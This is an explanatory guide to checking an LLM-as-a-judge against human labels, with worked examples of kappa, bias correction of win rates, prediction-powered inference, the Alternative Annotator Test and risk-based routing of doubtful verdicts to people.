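Next, the team splits the labelled comparisons. With 300, it might use 100 to choose the judge and adjust the template, and leave the other 200 untouched until the final test. Testing on the first 100 would overstate the judge's agreement with people, because the team picked the template that did best on those comparisons. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports this problem with an automatic labeller that the researchers had adjusted on the same responses they used to measure its agreement with people. They then checked it on 120 responses that a person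 had labelled blind.

Three labels for each of 300 comparisons would cost $900 at the $1 per question that Zheng and colleagues paid in 2023, though experts would cost far more.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose the 200 final comparisons come from several recent candidates, each compared with the same baseline, and there are no ties.

| | People prefer the candidate | People prefer the baseline |
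|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the candidate | 90 | 30 |
| Judge picks the baseline | 10 | 70 |

The judge agrees with people on 160 of the 200 comparisons, or 80%. But guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and people would agree if their choices were unrelated. People prefer the candidate 50% of the time and the judge picks it 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose the candidate in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of comparisons and the baseline in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. When people's labels are evenly split, chance agreement is 50% however often the judge picks the candidate, so 80% agreement always gives a kappa of 0.6.

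An agreement rate of 80% can be worthless when the labels are uneven. Suppose people prefer the candidate in 90 of 100 comparisons. The judge also picks the candidate 90 times but misses all ten of the baseline's wins. Agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

Kappa also depends on how often people prefer the candidate. If they preferred it 90% of the time, the judge in the table would agree with them on more comparisons (88%), but its kappa would fall to 0.47. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on the two columns instead, which gives (90% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 80% in both cases.

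Whether a judge's kappa is good also depends on how well people agree with one another. On PandaLM's test set, Yang and colleagues found that the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, while people reached 0.920. On the Judge's Verdict data, the best judge had a lower kappa, 0.620, but this was higher than people's 0.562.

### Correcting a biased win rate

Kappa doesn't show which side the errors favour. In the table, 30 of the judge's 40 errors favour the candidate, so the win rates it gives the candidate will usually be too high.

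Suppose the judge now picks a new candidate in 56% of 500 comparisons with the baseline. Let t be the candidate's true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons it would win if people judged them. The judge picks the candidate in 90% of the cases where people do, and in 30% of the cases where people prefer the baseline:

observed win rate = 0.90 × t + 0.30 × (1 − t) = 0.30 + 0.60 × t

t = (0.56 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.43

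The apparent winner has an estimated true win rate of 43%, so it is probably worse than the baseline. With this judge, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would score 60%, and one that people never preferred would score 30%.

The general formula is:

true win rate = (p + b − 1) ÷ (c + b − 1)

Here p is the observed win rate, c is the judge's accuracy when people prefer the candidate (0.90) and b is its accuracy when they prefer the baseline (0.70). Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges.

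If c and b are the same for every candidate, the correction changes the win rates but not their order. It also widens the gaps between candidates, since two that are 10 points apart in people's judgment are only 6 points apart in this judge's scores.

### The extra uncertainty

The corrected win rate depends on three estimates, p, b and c, and each has its own sampling error. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues calculate the 95% margin like this:

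margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀ + t² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₁) ÷ (c + b − 1)

With n = 500 judged comparisons, m₀ = 100 labelled comparisons where people preferred the baseline and m₁ = 100 where they preferred the candidate, the margin is about 12 points, which gives a corrected interval from 31% to 55%. The uncorrected interval, from 52% to 60%, would have suggested a clear win for the candidate. The corrected interval includes 50%, so it doesn't show whether the candidate wins or loses.

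More verdicts from the judge would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would still be about 9.5 points, because extra verdicts wouldn't improve the team's estimates of the judge's error rates.

The correction becomes unreliable when c + b is close to 1, because the judge's choices are then almost unrelated to people's. If c is 0.55 and b is 0.50, the formula divides by 0.05, so a one-point change in the observed win rate moves the corrected one by 20 points. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −8% for the original judge if its observed win rate were 25%. Lee and colleagues cut such results off at 0% or 100%, but one far outside that range suggests that the error rates don't fit the new comparisons.

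A judge's error rates often differ between datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of an image benchmark. Correcting the estimate with error rates measured on four other image sets gave results from 42% to 87%, while using error rates measured against human labels gave 48%. Error rates can also differ between candidates, as with the judges that were more lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, so some of the labelled comparisons should include the new candidate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another way to build error rates into the estimate, with a version that lets them vary between kinds of output.

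Allowing ties requires more human labels, because with three possible verdicts there are six error rates to estimate instead of two, and rare verdicts may have too few examples.

A correction based on few labels can make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from 2023 using Chatbot Arena comparisons. They used 10% of the human votes to estimate error rates and the rest for testing. They repeated this with 100 random splits and counted how often the whole ranking matched the human one.

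| Judge | Uncorrected ranking fully right | Corrected ranking fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for estimating error rates | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's ranking was already mostly right, and the correction added more noise than it removed until there were more labels.

Human labels can also show whether a suspected bias needs correcting. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length correlated at 0.79 with people's scores for a set of summaries, and removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best ones. The same method helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't reflect the judge's preferences in presentation.

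### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge has compared the new candidate with the baseline on 5,000 questions, and both the judge and people have compared the same two models on another 200.

1. Average the judge's verdicts on the large set. The judge gives the candidate 56%.
2. Find the average error on the labelled set. People prefer the candidate in 88 of the 200 comparisons (44%) and the judge picks it in 113 (56.5%), so the human result is 12.5 points lower.
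3. Add this difference to the first average: 56% − 12.5 = 43.5%.

The judge's bias cancels out on average, but the 200 labels alone already give an estimate of 44%. The judge is useful only if it narrows the margin. A common refinement takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the judge less influence when its verdicts match people's poorly. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 79 of the candidate's 88 wins and 78 of the baseline's 112. The margins are then:

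| Method, using the same 200 labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Formula with the judge's two accuracies | ±9.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±5.6 points |

The formula does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate whichever answer people prefer must be right more than 85% of the time before their correction can beat the same number of human labels used alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction does better when the true win rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

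The formula's advantage is that a team can reuse old labels. In the first table, people preferred the candidates in 100 comparisons and the judge picked them in 120, a difference of 10 points. Prediction-powered inference with those labels would give the new candidate 46% instead of the formula's 43%. The results differ because the judge's average error depends on how often people prefer the candidate. The formula accounts for this, provided that c and b stay the same.

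### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

The benefit of prediction-powered inference depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. It can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

In the example, r² is about 0.35, so 200 labels are worth at most about 310. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better if the labels are a random sample, each verdict has two possible values, and the method uses only the verdicts.

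They also proved that the multiplier is at most two when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. A model succeeds by answering an exam question correctly or winning a pairwise comparison. If a candidate's true win rate is 85% and the judge agrees with people on 80% of its comparisons, combining 500 human labels with any number of the judge's verdicts gives an estimate no more precise than 1,000 human labels alone would.

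The limit matters most for the strongest models, which make so few mistakes that a weaker judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a judge grades 85% of correct answers and 85% of incorrect answers accurately, and two models each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Model with 50% accuracy | Model with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 425 | 85 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 75 | 135 |
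| Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth | 1,960 labels | 1,350 labels |

A weaker judge can also put strong models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues created improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers to MMLU, then marked them using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but the ranking was badly distorted because a corrected answer was marked wrong whenever GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude.

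In pairwise tests, even the strongest model wins only about half its comparisons with an equally strong baseline, so the condition for the factor-of-two limit may not hold. The formula with r still applies, but its results are no more encouraging. Suppose wins are evenly split and the judge's errors favour neither side. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time, as GPT-4 did on close pairs in 2023, then makes 500 human labels as useful as at most about 595 labels without a judge. The judge would need to agree with people about 85% of the time to double the labels' usefulness.

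In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier stayed below two for all six MT-Bench models. On MMLU, with judges giving a single answer to each question, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answers raised the multiplier somewhat. The multiplier can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four.

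### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct, which is doubtful when three people read the same two answers and split two to one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's labels and the judge's with the labels from the others. It then calculates how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does, so ties count toward both.

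Suppose the judge does at least as well as the person on 80% of items, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 88%. Because the judge is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance from the person's score: 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers. The judge wins against an expert if its 80% is significantly higher than 68% (88% minus 20 points). It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

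Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On most datasets at least one model passed, but on MT-Bench's pairwise comparisons no model beat any of the three experts, even with the 20-point allowance. GPT-4o came closest, doing at least as well as an expert on 77% of items on average. A judge can fail the test without being worse than people, because the sample may be too small to produce a significant result.

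The size of the allowance can decide whether a model passes. Nearly every model passed when it was above 30 points and nearly every model failed when it was below 5 points, so a team needs to choose it before seeing the results. Unreliable labellers can also make the test easier to pass, so the team should report how well they agree with one another.

The way people give their labels also affects the measured agreement. Suppose a reader finds both "A is better" and "tie" reasonable verdicts on two condolence letters, and picks A. The judge also rates both verdicts as reasonable, but outputs "tie". The test counts this as a disagreement, even though the reader and the judge assessed the letters the same way.

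Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting people mark every verdict they find reasonable. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges that looked best when people had to pick one option performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the fuller labels. They point out that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it corrects the judge towards whatever labels people gave.

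### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

A team can also save labels by having people decide only the comparisons on which the judge is least reliable. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) assigns a risk score to each majority verdict of a panel without using human labels.

Each judge decides the comparison normally and again after a change, such as swapping the answers or altering the instructions. A statistical model predicts each judge's verdict from the others'. The risk score combines three warning signs: the panel has no clear preference (u), individual judges are unsure or don't fit the prediction (c), and the verdict is sensitive to the changes (s). Each is a percentile from 0 to 1 that shows how unusual the comparison is:

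risk = 1 − [(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]^(1/3)

If u and c are 0.5 and s is 0.9, the risk is 0.71. With all three at 0.5, it would be 0.5.

The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong. The last column follows from the other two.

| Test | All items | Half with the lowest risk | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 34.3% | 19.5% | about 49% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | about 50% |
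| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | about 40% |
| HaluEval, on invented facts | 19.4% | 7.9% | about 31% |
| LLMEval², 40 test items | 21.0% | 16.0% | about 26% |

On Chatbot Arena, the riskier half of the verdicts were little better than chance, so it makes sense to have people decide those. But nearly a fifth of the trusted verdicts differed from the human vote, partly because visitors disagree with one another, so people should check a random sample of those verdicts too.

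Saving human labels this way can be expensive. The Chatbot Arena test used 17 judges and 34 verdicts per comparison. At Arena-Hard-Auto's 2024 price, those verdicts would cost $0.68, not far below $1 for a human label. Smaller panels and cheaper models would reduce the cost.

A mistake that all the judges make under every condition may still get a low risk score. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns about such shared errors. Its adaptive filters need about 100 trusted labels.

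Dropping the doubtful comparisons can bias the win rate. If a candidate's best answers are the hardest to judge, leaving them out makes the candidate look worse. Dorner and colleagues give a similar warning about judges that abstain when they are unsure.

### What a report should state

Readers need to know where the "human" labels came from. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples that served as ground truth, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper says so openly. Besides the judge's settings and its consistency when the answers are swapped, a report should state:

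- how the team chose the labelled comparisons, how many there were and which candidates they included
- who labelled them, with what expertise and instructions, and whether they could see the judge's verdicts
- how often the labellers agreed with one another, and how the team settled disagreements
- which labels the team used to choose the judge or template, and which it kept for the final test
- the full table of the judge's verdicts against people's, including ties and unreadable verdicts, with agreement and kappa
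- the raw and corrected win rates, the correction method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels
- whether the labels used for the correction came from the same candidates and kinds of question as the results
- the allowance in the Alternative Annotator Test, if the team used it, and the reason for choosing it
- how many comparisons people decided instead of the judge, and the rule for selecting them
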